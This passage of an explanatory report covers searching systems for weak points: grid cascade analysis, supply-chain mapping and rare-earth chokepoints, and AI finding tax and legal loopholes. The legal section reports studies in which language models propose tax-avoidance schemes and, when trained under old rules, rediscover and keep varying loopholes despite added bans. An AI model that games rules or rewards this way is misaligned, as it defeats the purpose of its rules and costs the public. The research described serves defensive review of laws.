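A typical N-k search would probably have missed this failure. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the operators had calculated that morning that the system was N-1 secure. Checking larger combinations might not have helped, because the first large disconnection followed the loss of a single transformer. The usual cascade simulation removes overloaded lines, but these lines were carrying too little power. A search based on the DC approximation could not have found the problem, because that method does not model voltage levels.

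The two-level method also assumes that operators respond as well as possible. Here the three large disconnections took 20 seconds, too little time for operators to switch the remaining reactors by hand. A search that assumed they could do so would have classified the grid as safe.

A different search might have found the danger if it had included a full voltage calculation, the voltage at which each generator disconnects, and realistic delays for manual switching. Some research is moving in this direction. For example, *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) studies how a 118-node grid behaves after a fault. But accurate data would have been hard to get. Many generators' protection settings differed from the official requirements, so a model based on those requirements would have been wrong about when the generators disconnect. Someone would have had to collect the actual settings, including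 those of small rooftop solar systems, some of which also disconnected.

Engineers would also have needed a reason to look for a kind of cascade that Europe had never experienced. They now have one, and ENTSO-E has since blamed excessive voltage for a blackout in North Macedonia too, according to Balkan Green Energy News.

### Repairing a grid

The most obvious repair to the invented grid is a second line between the town and the city. The grid could then survive the loss of any two lines if the operator responded in time. Whether the line is worth building depends on how often lines 3 and 4 fail together. If each is out of service 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are out 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year, and the town loses about 44 megawatt-hours a year. If each lost megawatt-hour costs the town £10,000, a £30 million line would take nearly 70 years to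 pay for itself.

The case for the new line is much stronger if both existing lines run along the same valley, where one storm or one attacker could cut them together. A worst-case search finds how much damage a combination of failures would do, but planners have to estimate the probability of that combination separately. They might prefer a battery in the town to a new line, since it could supply the town for a few hours while crews repair a line.

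New high-voltage lines are among the slowest repairs. They usually cost millions of dollars per mile and often take about a decade to complete, largely because of permits and local opposition. Large transformers cost several million dollars each and commonly take two to four years to arrive. Keeping spares shortens the wait, but many transformers are built for a particular site and don't fit elsewhere. A spare also needs to be far enough from the original that a fire like the one at North Hyde can't disable both.

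Changing protection settings is usually much cheaper than building new lines, because it mainly takes engineers' time. After the Iberian blackout, ENTSO-E recommended changing these settings and how generators control voltage, along with better monitoring of swings in the grid and emergency systems that can handle rapid voltage changes. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* says the remedies are already technically available but regulation has to adapt. Generators that faced no penalty for providing too little voltage control had little reason to improve it. New lines alone would have been a poor remedy, since lightly loaded lines raise the voltage.

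Each repair needs testing before and after installation, and learned models are poorly suited to testing new lines. In Jolotia and Pareek's tests of a version of GENCO adapted to a 118-node grid, errors grew to as much as 5.5 times their original size after lines were removed, and as much as 20 times after one was added. This is probably because the training data included grids with lines removed but none with lines added. Planners can run the exact calculation instead, because they have only a few designs to compare.

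Searches will miss some failures, so operators also plan to contain them. Islanding means deliberately splitting a grid into areas that can each balance their own supply and demand. In the invented grid, if the main station failed, the city could separate from the rest and use the backup station to meet 80 MW of its 100 MW demand. Islanding works only if each island has enough generation and voltage control of its own and is separated before the cascade reaches it.

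After a complete blackout, engineers need power stations that can start without outside electricity, which is called a black start. They restore power to small areas around these stations, then connect those areas to each other. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored nearly 12 hours after the blackout and Spain's after nearly 15½ hours, according to the trade publication Power Peak Digest. Some of the first black-start attempts failed, and some lines disconnected repeatedly. ENTSO-E recommends testing black-start equipment and the communications that crews rely on. These tests cost far less than a new power line and are useful whatever caused the blackout.

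## Supply chains: finding suppliers that many firms share without knowing it

A manufacturer that buys the same part from two suppliers expects one to cover for the other. Suppose each has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent. The chance that both fail is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. But suppose both also buy a chemical from the same plant, which has a 5% chance of failing too. The manufacturer loses both suppliers if the plant fails, or if the plant keeps running but both suppliers fail for their own reasons (95% of 0.25%). The total chance is about 5.2%, 21 times the risk the manufacturer thinks it is taking.

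A third supplier that uses the same plant would lower the figure only to 5.0%, while one that gets the chemical elsewhere, with the same 5% failure rate, would lower it to about 0.26%. To choose between them, the manufacturer has to know who supplies its suppliers, and it usually doesn't. The political scientists Farrell and Newman write in *Weak Links in Finance and Supply Chains are Easily Weaponized* (2022) that companies often know their direct suppliers and sometimes the next tier, but little beyond that.

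The chemical plant is a sub-tier supplier, meaning a supplier's supplier or one further up the chain. The first problem with supply chains is that nobody has a complete map of them, whereas power grid operators have detailed maps of their networks but struggle to search them.

### Piecing the map together

Tax records give the fullest picture of trade within a country. Where firms report value added tax on each large sale, the records show who sold to whom and for how much. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2021) used such records to reconstruct a network of 91,595 Hungarian firms. The records were anonymous, so the researchers could show that fragile points existed but couldn't warn the companies. The United States is the only member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, without a value added tax.

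Customs documents name the companies and goods in international shipments. *Resilient Supply and Demand Networks (RSDN)* (Dewhurst, 2024) describes a collection of 2 billion of these documents, covering 2 million companies. The collection came from only 11 countries and captured about 20% of international trade. It left out trade within a country and shipments within a company. Misspellings and translations can make one company look like several. Dewhurst's team removed most logistics companies, because a firm that carries every kind of goods would seem to connect unrelated industries.

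Company reports and news articles can fill some of the gaps. A language model can read a sentence such as "we buy all our bearings from one plant in Ohio" and record it as a link between two firms. But the law requires companies to disclose only some of their suppliers, as *Discovering Supply Chain Links with Augmented Intelligence* (2021) points out, so these sources leave out many relationships.

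Link prediction is used to infer these unrecorded relationships. A program learns from known links which kinds of firms trade with each other, then estimates how likely any other pair is to trade. Researchers first built such programs to recommend new business partners, according to *Reconstructing supply networks* (2023), a review of the field. According to *A Knowledge Graph Perspective on Supply Chain Resilience* (2023), Brintrup and colleagues were the first to apply the method to a supply network, in 2018. They manually chose the features that the program compared.

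In 2022, Kosasih and Brintrup used a graph neural network to search a car industry network for links that the buyer didn't know about. This kind of model describes each firm with a list of numbers, which might initially represent its industry and revenue. It repeatedly blends each firm's numbers with those of its trading partners, so after two rounds they also reflect the partners' partners. The model then compares the numbers for two firms and scores how likely they are to trade. Later work added information such as products and locations to the network. *Enhancing Supply Chain Visibility with Generative AI* (2024) explores generative models for the same task.

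### Why a predicted link needs checking

Researchers usually test these models by hiding some known links and seeing how well the model separates them from random pairs of firms. A model can score well on this test even if most of the links it predicts across a whole network are false, because real links are so rare. In a sample that Diem and colleagues took from the Hungarian network, 4,070 firms had 4,845 links out of about 16.6 million possible ones. A model that found 90% of the real links and wrongly flagged 1% of the other pairs would predict about 4,360 real links and 165,600 false ones, so only one in 39 of its predictions would be right.

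An analyst therefore has to check the most likely predictions by searching for other evidence or asking the companies. *Discovering Supply Chain Links with Augmented Intelligence* reports strong performance at finding unknown suppliers when analysts work with the model's predictions, but this is weaker evidence of how well the model would do alone. A model may also do worst where records are scarcest, which is where buyers most need help.

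A false link could lead the manufacturer in the example to drop a good supplier because it seems to depend on the same plant as its other supplier. A missing link leaves the manufacturer believing that its risk is 0.25% when it is 5.2%. A single link can also completely change how dangerous a firm appears to a whole economy.

### Which failures would spread furthest

Diem and colleagues developed the Economic Systemic Risk Index (ESRI) to rank firms by the damage their failure would do. It estimates the share of an economy's output that would be affected if one firm failed and nobody replaced what it sold or bought:

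ESRI of firm *i* = sum over all firms *j* of (*s*ⱼ / *S*) × (1 − *h*ⱼ)

Here *s*ⱼ is firm *j*'s sales, *S* is the total sales of all firms, and *h*ⱼ is the fraction of its output that firm *j* can still produce once the effects of the failure have spread.

To find *h*, the researchers remove firm *i* in a simulation. Its customers cut production because they lack an input, and its suppliers cut production because they have lost a buyer. The effects spread to those firms' own customers and suppliers until nothing more changes. Losing an essential input, such as rubber for a tyre maker, can stop production entirely, while losing a consulting service only reduces it. The simulation treats suppliers with a small market share as easier to replace.

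In an invented economy with total sales of £100 million, a valve maker with sales of £1 million is the only supplier of a pump maker with sales of £19 million, which is the only supplier of a boiler maker with sales of £30 million. If the valve maker fails, all three stop, so the valve maker's ESRI is 0.01 + 0.19 + 0.30 = 0.50. A cleaning company with sales of £10 million would rank well above the valve maker by size, but its ESRI is only about 0.10 because its customers can manage without it for a while.

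In Hungary, the failure of any one of 32 firms would put about 23% of the country's output at risk, and only 165 firms put more than 1% at risk. The largest of the 32 was roughly 10,000 times the size of the smallest. About two thirds of them formed a core whose members depended so heavily on one another that the failure of one would stop the rest. The other third were mostly small firms that supplied the core. Size was a good guide to the risk posed by most other firms, but two of similar size could still put very different shares of output at risk.

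The 23% figure depends on which inputs count as essential. When the researchers assumed every input was essential, 66 firms each put about 42% of output at risk. When they assumed none was, the group of extremely risky firms disappeared. They decided which inputs were essential for each industry, because no survey had established what each firm could do without. They also left out imports and exports, a serious omission for a small country that trades heavily. The ranking is more useful as a list of firms to investigate than as a forecast of losses.

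It also goes out of date quickly. Of the 32 firms in the riskiest group in 2016, 12 had left it by 2017 and 12 others had joined. Some small firms went from negligible to extreme risk within the year. Diem and colleagues can't tell exactly why, but these firms may have started supplying a firm in the core. If so, one link that a model wrongly predicts or misses could change a small firm's score just as much.

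### How long a factory can run without a part

A company usually has the narrower concern of how long it could keep producing if a supplier stopped. Simchi-Levi, an operations researcher then at MIT, proposed comparing two lengths of time. Time to recover is how long a site in the supply chain would take to return to full function. If another plant could make up the lost volume by adding a shift, that counts as recovery. Time to survive is the longest the chain could keep meeting demand after the site failed, as MIT News explains.

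The figures below are invented.

| Part | Time to recover | Time to survive | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals | 10 weeks | 3 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Paint | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | None |
| Seat fabric | 2 weeks | 40 weeks | None |

The company should start with the seals, even if they cost only a few pence each. It can multiply the seven weeks by its weekly losses and compare the result with the cost of holding more seals. It could also stock less seat fabric and spend the savings on seals.

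Ranking risks by expected loss requires an estimate of how likely each failure is. Simchi-Levi and colleagues, in *Managing Risks and Disruptions in Automotive Supply Chain*, postpone that estimate until the company knows how much damage a failure would do. Ford used their method to identify risks it had not recognised and to plan its response to disruptions. Supply Chain Digest reports that Ford could have kept meeting demand for many months after losing some supplier sites (their "time to survive"), so it had a chance to reduce stocks.

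In February 2020, Simchi-Levi and a colleague also used the method to predict that the pandemic's effect on supply chains would peak in mid-March and force thousands of companies to slow or close plants in the United States and Europe. *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026), from Purdue University, which now employs Simchi-Levi, notes that press reports in the week of 16 March described widespread shutdowns. The match is weak evidence for the method, because lockdowns and fear of infection also closed factories that month.

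Estimates of time to recover rely on information from suppliers, who have a reason to sound optimistic. Two suppliers may each promise to recover within two weeks without knowing that both would depend on the same plant. The comparison is therefore no more reliable than the map of sub-tier suppliers.

### DARPA's forward and reverse stress tests

DARPA, which ran the AI Cyber Challenge, is trying to combine mapping and testing in one programme. The programme aims to protect military supplies from accidental and deliberate disruption, according to DARPA's *Resilient Supply-and-Demand Networks*. DARPA wants up-to-date maps of individual suppliers and their trading relationships, and tools for finding weaknesses and simulating shocks. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Raytheon, Two Six seek to safeguard the military supply chain* reports that the programme runs for five years in three phases.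 USC CREATE's *Resilient Supply-Demand Networks* describes how one team, led by Raytheon BBN, combines a model of individual firms with a model of the whole economy.

The maps are large. Dewhurst, who managed the programme, describes a copper network built from customs papers, with 127,659 companies and 7.4 million connections. Keeping only the largest trading relationships reduced it to 209 companies, which makes the map easier to read but could remove a small supplier that many firms depend on.

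A forward stress test starts with a chosen shock and simulates its effects. In one of Dewhurst's examples, the analyst disables copper companies in Chile and the system highlights the firms that suffer most. One is a Portuguese metal company that imports from two refiners, both in Chile. The drawback is that the analyst has to think of the shock first.

A reverse stress test starts with an unacceptable outcome and works back to what could cause it. Smith, Gaiewski and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Reverse Stress Testing for Supply Chain Resilience*, with funding from DARPA's programme. They looked for the most likely causes of a 5%, 20% or 50% fall in US imports of copper wire. Using trade records from 2018 to 2024, they traced losses back from wire to refined copper, unrefined copper and ore.

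At each stage, the method divides a loss among suppliers according to how much their exports have varied in the past, including how far they rose and fell together. Suppose supplier A's exports have a variance of 6, supplier B's have a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1. Adding the covariance to each variance gives 7 for A and 3 for B, so the most likely way to lose 100 tonnes is for A to deliver 70 tonnes less and B 30 tonnes less. The researchers repeat the calculation for the suppliers of A and B, then run it many times with slightly different variances to allow for uncertainty.

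Canada was the largest source of predicted losses, which is unsurprising because most US imports of copper wire come from there. In the 50% case, its wire exports fell by about 85,000 tonnes, nearly ten times as much as Mexico's, which came second. Smith and colleagues put more emphasis on the earlier stages, where several small and medium producers together could cause a serious loss.

That finding is less secure. For a 5% loss of wire, the basic calculation ranked Turkey, Spain, Brazil, the United States and Georgia highest for ore, while the repeated calculations ranked Canada, the United States, Australia, Taiwan and Papua New Guinea highest. Only the United States was on both lists. The trade records also showed no Canadian imports of refined copper for making wire, perhaps because Canada refines its own, so the method couldn't trace the largest loss any further back.

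The study also treats each country as a single supplier, so it can't show that two wire makers depend on the same refinery. Grouping firms can hide large differences between them. Diem and colleagues found that 56% of pairs of Hungarian electronic component makers bought from no industry in common, so the effects of a failure depended heavily on which firm failed. The trial shows that the calculation can run on real trade data, but it doesn't test whether any repair would work. Some of its authors belong to the US Army laboratory that evaluates the programme for the government.

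A more basic limitation is that the method relies only on past variation. A country that has exported steadily for years appears safe, even if its government could stop exports tomorrow. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that political events could change the results.

### When a government controls the shared supplier

China's 2025 export controls on rare earths were one such event. Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which are used in the powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and weapons. In 2024 China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91% and made 94% of the magnets, according to the International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets containing them. Exports fell sharply, and some carmakers elsewhere had to cut production or close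 plants temporarily.

In October 2025 China announced controls on five more elements and on foreign-made products that contained Chinese rare earths or relied on Chinese technology. It suspended these wider controls the following month as part of a deal with the United States. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licensing rules were still in force on 1 December, according to *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) in the newsletter Global Rift.

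*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) had already described this kind of pressure. Many economic networks depend on a few hubs, and a government with authority over a hub can use it to gather information about adversaries or to cut them off from the network. Case-by-case export licences could serve both purposes if applicants have to name the final user.

Only some hubs give a government this power. Farrell uses the term chokepoint only for something that buyers can't easily get elsewhere. Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that control requires a near monopoly, not just a leading market share. Rare earth refining meets that test, as do dollar payments, which the United States controls.

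Unlike a fire or a flood, a licensing system lets a government choose who suffers. *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that China exported record quantities of magnets in the first half of 2026 while limiting supplies to the United States and Japan. An attacker can also obstruct efforts to repair the weakness. In June China placed export controls on ten US organisations, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are building an alternative supply. Shanghai Metals Market expects these controls to have a largely symbolic effect on magnet exports but to raise costs and cause delays for the American projects (*China Hits Back*).

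AI mapping would have added little here, because the dependence was already well known. China had halted rare earth shipments to Japan in 2010, and Farrell and Newman listed the metals among the known vulnerabilities in 2022. Mapping is more useful for obscure dependencies. Before the pandemic, for example, few people knew that one German manufacturer made about 75% of the machines that process fabric for high-quality medical masks.

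A map of such firms would also help a government that wanted to do harm. In 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on a Russian businessman and his companies, including the aluminium producer Rusal. It eased the sanctions after learning they might devastate European carmakers and other businesses. With a better map, the United States could have avoided harming its allies, but a hostile government could use the same map to find the most damaging target. Farrell and Newman still want governments to map these networks, but also to consider the security risks of sharing the data.

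### Stocks, redesign and second sources

Stockpiling is the quickest repair. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that a one-year stock of the magnet rare earths that other countries import from China would have a net operating cost of about $200 million. This excludes most of the purchase price, which the owner recovers by selling or using the stock. Magnets come in many company-specific designs, so the IEA's *2025 was the year when the risks of highly concentrated critical minerals* suggests that companies should stockpile their own. Some other materials are harder to store. Lithium hydroxide, used in batteries, lasts only about six months. A stock lengthens the time to survive a disruption, but it will run out unless someone develops another supply.

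Redesigning products reduces the need for the material. After China's 2010 restrictions, the Japanese government worked with industry to use less of the rare earths, and Japan's demand for them is now 30% below its 2010 level. This repair still works if a new supplier turns out to be unreliable, but engineers have to test the new designs, and in some products the material has no good substitute.

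Second sources take the longest to set up and cost the most. The IEA estimates that meeting demand outside China with supplies from other countries would cost about $60 billion over ten years. It also estimates that refineries outside the dominant country cost between 20% and more than 150% more to build, and about 50% more to run.

The potential savings are much larger. The IEA calculates that if China fully enforced the controls it announced in 2025, production worth $6.5 trillion a year in other countries would be at risk. If spending $60 billion prevented one such year, it would pay for itself as long as the chance of such a year during the decade was above about 1%. But production at risk isn't the same as money lost, since factories can find substitutes or catch up later. If the loss were a tenth as large, the chance would have to be above 9%. After the events of 2025, the spending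 still looks like a good investment.

A second source can also share a weakness with the first. An Australian rare earth mine that sends its ore to China for refining gives a carmaker little protection. Outside China, planned refineries could process only about two thirds of the newly mined rare earths by 2035, and planned magnet factories could use only about a third. New magnet factories may also need Chinese equipment. For one important process, only one company outside China makes the equipment, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones.

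Ranking firms by risk can make backup suppliers more affordable by showing where they matter most. Diem and colleagues suggest requiring a backup supplier for every critical product that the riskiest firms buy. In Hungary that would have meant starting with a few dozen companies out of more than 90,000. Planners also need to check that the new links don't create new risks. *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* (2025) simulates such changes, but recalculating the ESRI after each one takes so much computing that the simulations covered only parts of national networks.

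### Why firms spend too little on repair

A repair can be worthwhile for an industry but not for any single company in it. Suppose ten manufacturers depend on the same chemical plant, which has a 5% chance of failing each year, and a failure would cost each of them £20 million. Each would lose an average of £1 million a year. A backup plant costs £3 million a year, so no manufacturer would pay for it alone, although it would save the ten of them an average of £10 million a year. Mapping could help, because the manufacturers have to know that they share a plant before they can agree to split the cost of a backup.

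DARPA gives a similar reason for its programme, which is that firms may lack both the incentive and the authority to make a whole network more resilient. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* cites research showing that most firms also do little to prepare for unlikely but severe disruptions. A firm has to pay for a backup supplier every year and may never see the benefit.

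New refineries and magnet factories are also hard to finance, because customers want proof that a plant works before they sign a long contract, while investors want the contract before they pay for construction. A guaranteed minimum price or a government promise to buy part of the output can solve this. The extra cost to consumers would often be small. The IEA estimates that tripling rare earth prices would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car, though the effect on magnet makers would be much larger.

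Public finance commitments for critical minerals in advanced economies reached about $65 billion in 2025, more than four times the 2023 figure, but governments have paid out considerably less than they promised.

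## Statutes and tax codes: searching the law for loopholes

A loophole lets someone follow the words of a rule while defeating its purpose. AI can already find loopholes, although many of the schemes it proposes would fail. Closing a loophole usually takes much longer than finding it, because the change often requires a vote.

### A tax shelter that worked as written

The straddle was a popular US tax shelter until Congress restricted it in 1981. It relied on the sensible rule that an investment loss counts for tax in the year the investor sells.

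Suppose an investor has made $100,000 on shares and wants to postpone the tax. The investor buys two silver contracts, one that gains value when the price of silver rises and one that loses the same amount. By late December, one contract has lost $100,000 and the other has gained $100,000. The investor sells the losing contract on the last trading day of the year and the winning one on the first trading day of the next. This year's loss cancels the profit on the shares, and the gain falls into next year, when the investor can do the same again. At a tax rate of 40%, the investor keeps $40,000 for an extra year without losing anything.

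The rule's drafters had assumed that someone who sells at a loss is poorer. Section 1092 of the tax code repaired the rule by letting investors deduct such a loss only to the extent that it exceeds their untaxed gain on the offsetting contract. Here the two are equal, so the investor can deduct nothing until they sell the winning contract too.

### How a loophole differs from a software flaw

Bruce Schneier, the security researcher who criticised Project Glasswing's secrecy, has compared tax law with software for years. He defines a hack as something a system permits but its designers neither expected nor wanted. He accepts in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (Schneier, 2026) that this definition is subjective. An input that crashes a program proves that the program has a bug, but there is no such test for a statute, because someone has to decide what the legislature wanted.

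The 2017 US tax law shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as a loophole. One drafting mistake left bereaved military families with surprise tax bills of $10,000 or more. In *Hacking the Tax Code*, Schneier calls this a bug but not a vulnerability, since nobody could exploit it. The same law gave oil and gas investment partnerships a special tax break that lobbyists had sought. A rival politician might see that as a loophole, but the law's sponsors intended it. People who profit from a real mistake may also defend it, and Congress or the tax agency sometimes makes its use legal afterwards.

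Law also differs from software because a judge can consider a rule's purpose, while a computer runs code as written. In 1935 the US Supreme Court denied tax benefits to a corporate reorganisation that followed the statute's wording but had no business purpose. Many countries now have general anti-avoidance rules that give courts or tax authorities similar power. These powers stop many schemes without changing the statute's text, but they make the law less predictable for honest taxpayers, and courts have to settle each dispute separately.

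### Shelter Check

Andrew Blair-Stanek, a tax law professor, and the computer scientists Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme want to use AI to find tax shelters before accountants and lawyers do. In *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023), they say their proposed system, Shelter Check, is meant for academic researchers, Congress, the courts and the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. One model would propose schemes from the text of the law, and another would discard those that don't work. Experts would check the rest so that the government could close the loopholes.

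*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) uses 36 known schemes to test whether models can do these jobs. Of these, 29 come from the IRS's public registry of abusive transactions. Each entry in the dataset contains the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's starting position and goals, the steps of the scheme and an analysis of why it arguably works. Each took a specialist at least nine hours to prepare. The researchers also wrote a version of every scheme with one step changed so that it fails.

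They asked models whether each scheme was "viable" or "correct". A viable scheme has a reasonable basis in law, which can be enough to avoid penalties if the taxpayer discloses it. A correct scheme would also be upheld in court. The table shows the models' answers on viability when they did not have the expert analysis.

| Model | Real schemes judged viable | Sabotaged schemes judged viable |
|---|---|---|
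| OpenAI o3 | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude 4 | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| Llama 3.3 | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |

An expert would have rejected every sabotaged scheme. The first three models also rejected them all when asked about correctness instead, but only because the researchers had rewritten the changed steps until the models rejected them.

A filter this lenient leaves experts with a lot to read. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidate schemes, of which 50 would work. At o3's rates, the filter would keep about 49 of those 50 and 317 of the other 950. Experts would read about 366 schemes instead of 1,000, and roughly one in seven would work.

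Inventing a scheme was harder than judging one. The researchers gave two slightly older models the legal texts, starting facts and goals, but none of the steps. An expert judged that 11 of the 36 schemes from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, and 7 of the 36 from Claude 3.5. One of o1-preview's schemes appeared to be entirely new. When newer models graded a sample of these schemes, their grades agreed poorly with the expert's.

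Mistakes of this kind are a bigger problem for a tax agency than for a tax adviser. The adviser needs only a few viable schemes, and may never have to defend them because the client may never be audited. The agency has to work out which schemes are real and which are worth closing. To avoid helping advisers, the researchers released only five of the 36 schemes, but they shared the full set with IRS researchers.

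### What newer models can do

The usual test of whether a model can apply a tax statute is SARA, a set of 376 cases based on nine sections of the US tax code. OpenAI used one of the cases to demonstrate GPT-4 in 2023, and the model got the answer wrong. Models have since improved. *Solving versus Verifying* (September 2026) describes them as accurate enough to justify discussing their practical use, though with persistent gaps in their reasoning.

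SARA scores may overstate the models' ability, because the cases have been public since 2020 and could be in their training data. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) tests tax reasoning with this problem in mind. SARA is also a poor test of whether models can find loopholes. According to *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), SARA's creators edited the nine sections to make them self-contained and unambiguous, which removes much of what a tax adviser would exploit.

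Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They took 32 sets of real rules, in areas such as finance and health care, and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They then trained a fairly small, openly available model to score well under the old rules in a simulation, without asking it to look for loopholes. Whenever the model found one, the system added a rule against it and training continued.

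On average, the model rediscovered the loopholes behind 61% of the historical amendments. The same model found 54% when sampled many times without additional training, so most of the ability was there from the start. Some of it may be memory, since the loopholes were already publicly documented. The process took place in a simulation, and a second language model judged which strategies matched a historical amendment. It agreed with human reviewers in 93 of 100 sampled cases.

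In longer runs on five sets of rules, the model kept finding variants of exploits even after rules were added, because many of the new rules banned the wording of an exploit but left its mechanism intact. A law against pairing silver contracts would have failed in the same way, since investors could have switched to copper. Section 1092 is a better repair because it covers offsetting positions in many kinds of property.

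Researchers have also looked for new loopholes in current laws. *AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a German project that used language models to find "a substantial number of vulnerabilities" in German law. As far as the researchers know, none had been recorded before. They published only those they thought harmless. They also note that courts deal with most such exploits through interpretation, so German judges might not let anyone use some of the flaws they found.

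### How San Francisco used AI to shorten its laws

An AI search has already led San Francisco's legislature to change the law. The search was for obsolete duties, not loopholes, but the process included every step from finding a problem to voting on a remedy.

The project began when one city department asked for help finding its own outdated or duplicated reporting rules, according to Apolitical, a network for public servants. The City Attorney's Office was already working with Stanford University's RegLab, and the two widened the search to every report the law required from any part of the city government. They first defined what counted as a mandated report.

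*Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) describes RegLab's search system, the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA). The system divides a legal code into separate provisions and attaches the headings, definitions and cross-references that each one depends on, because a sentence such as "the director shall submit it every two years" means little without them. A language model then decides whether each provision fits the definition used for the search, and the system organises the results.

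STARA found 528 required reports in about 16 million words of city law. One provision required the director of public works to report every two years on newspaper racks. Another, about 80 years old, required quarterly reports from a redevelopment agency that already reported elsewhere. City Attorney David Chiu said the city would probably never have attempted the review without the tool.

#### How accurate was the search?

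*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) reports that the AI system STARA achieved near-perfect recall (it missed few relevant provisions) and high precision (few of its results were irrelevant) in listing federal crimes and the reports that Congress requires. Surani and colleagues, who built STARA, found it up to three times as accurate as a general-purpose AI system on complex searches. These tests covered one legal code at a time, and nobody had yet assessed STARA on a survey of all fifty states.

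In a separate check in San Francisco, STARA found all 111 of the city's known commissions, plus 33 unlisted ones. By comparison, Forescout's search of device software rediscovered only 40% of the known flaws. Commissions are easier to find than loopholes because the text creating a commission is usually explicit, whereas a loophole may depend on how several innocent-looking provisions combine.

#### What did the city repeal?

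San Francisco City Attorney Chiu's staff reviewed the findings by hand and asked departments which reports they still needed. In June 2025 Chiu proposed deleting or merging 174 reports, according to his office's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology*. That was 36% of the reports the city could change by ordinance.

The Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, passed the ordinance by 7 votes to 4 in July 2026, as Mission Local (2026) reported. By then it was 362 pages long. The board had postponed the vote for two weeks because several supervisors and the board's clerk said they could not make sense of all the changes. Supervisor Myrna Melgar used Claude to understand them and voted against the ordinance because she thought it combined too many policy decisions.

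Some of those decisions concerned oversight of the government. The ordinance cut audits of the city's surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years. Late amendments restored several other reports, including those on sexual harassment and domestic violence. Mission Local had earlier reported that Melgar asked if the city still needed to track whether women were paid the same as men. STARA could establish that the law required a report, but it could not determine whether the public would miss it.

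Combining hundreds of changes in one bill saves legislative time but makes it easier to remove a useful safeguard along with the obsolete ones. Supervisor Shamann Walton wanted smaller bills. The city could have dealt with reports from defunct programmes in one bill and any change that reduced oversight in another.

### Can legislatures keep up?

In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, Schneier expects AI to find loopholes faster than governments can close them. He argues that the skills that make models good at finding software flaws should also apply to tax codes and other complicated rules. Many of the schemes the models suggest won't work, but lawyers and accountants can pick out the good ones and sell them to wealthy clients. He is confident that large investment banks are already doing this in secret, though he offers no evidence. Software companies can release a patch within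 days, but amending a tax code generally takes years, and lobbyists may try to prevent it.

The time needed varies greatly with who can make the repair.

| Problem | Who acted | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Paying 2018 property tax early to avoid a new limit on deductions | The IRS, by a ruling | Ruled on before the end of 2017, the year the law passed |
| Obsolete reports in San Francisco | The city's legislature | 13 months from proposal to vote |
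| Repeated automatic delays to cheaper generic drugs under a 1984 law | Congress | Closed in 2003, 19 years after the law passed |
| Carried interest, which lowers the tax of investment fund managers | Nobody so far | Decades, and still open |

Schneier's argument is most convincing when only a new statute can close a loophole and someone influential profits from it, because finding the loophole faster then does little to speed up the repair. It is less convincing for loopholes that an agency or court can close by interpreting existing law. But even there, cheap AI advice could produce more schemes than officials and judges have time to consider.

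Finding a loophole before taxpayers do still reduces the revenue lost, even if Congress takes years to close it. Suppose a loophole costs the government $200 million a year once taxpayers start using it, and Congress closes it five years after learning of it. If the IRS notices the loophole two years after taxpayers do, it stays in use for seven years and costs $1.4 billion. If Shelter Check finds it a year before taxpayers do, they can use it for four years, and it costs $800 million. If someone finds it while the law is still a bill, and the legislature removes it, it costs nothing.

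### Testing a bill before it passes

Schneier himself raises that last possibility in response to his warning, suggesting in a piece for Harvard's Belfer Center that governments could test new tax laws for loopholes before passing them. He does not expect them to fix every loophole they find. He also warns of a dangerous transition period, because the laws already in force were written without such tests.

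Software companies have long checked products in this way. In *Posting Through the Singularity*, Shapiro (2026) recalls that Microsoft used a model checker, a tool based on mathematical logic, to find faults in device drivers before shipping them. For law, in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025) had simulated taxpayers search a formal model of the rules for profitable sequences of actions. Someone has to translate the statute into such a model by hand, which is expensive. Language models can read a bill directly, and Liu and colleagues suggest using their method to test rules before they take effect, with experts checking its findings.

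Drafters could avoid some of the translation by writing a formal version alongside the text. In a 2024 post on the Oxford Law Blogs, the tax scholar Sarah Lawsky recommends this for parts of tax law, but notes that some ambiguity, such as the meaning of "gift", is intentional. A test that treated every vague word as a flaw would produce many false positives, and removing the vagueness could take away the discretion courts use to stop abusive schemes. In Germany, the TUM Legal Tech Group at the Technical University of Munich is working on AI-supported drafting of tax law.

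Testing also needs a stable text and some time. Congress drafted the 2017 tax law in secret and passed it with no time for proofreading. Two of the 36 schemes in the Shelter Check collection exploit flaws in that law's language, so later tax bills would be an obvious place to start testing. Because a late amendment can open a new loophole, the final version needs testing as well as the first draft. Some of the largest loopholes depend on how several countries' tax laws interact, and one legislature can't close those by correcting its own bill.

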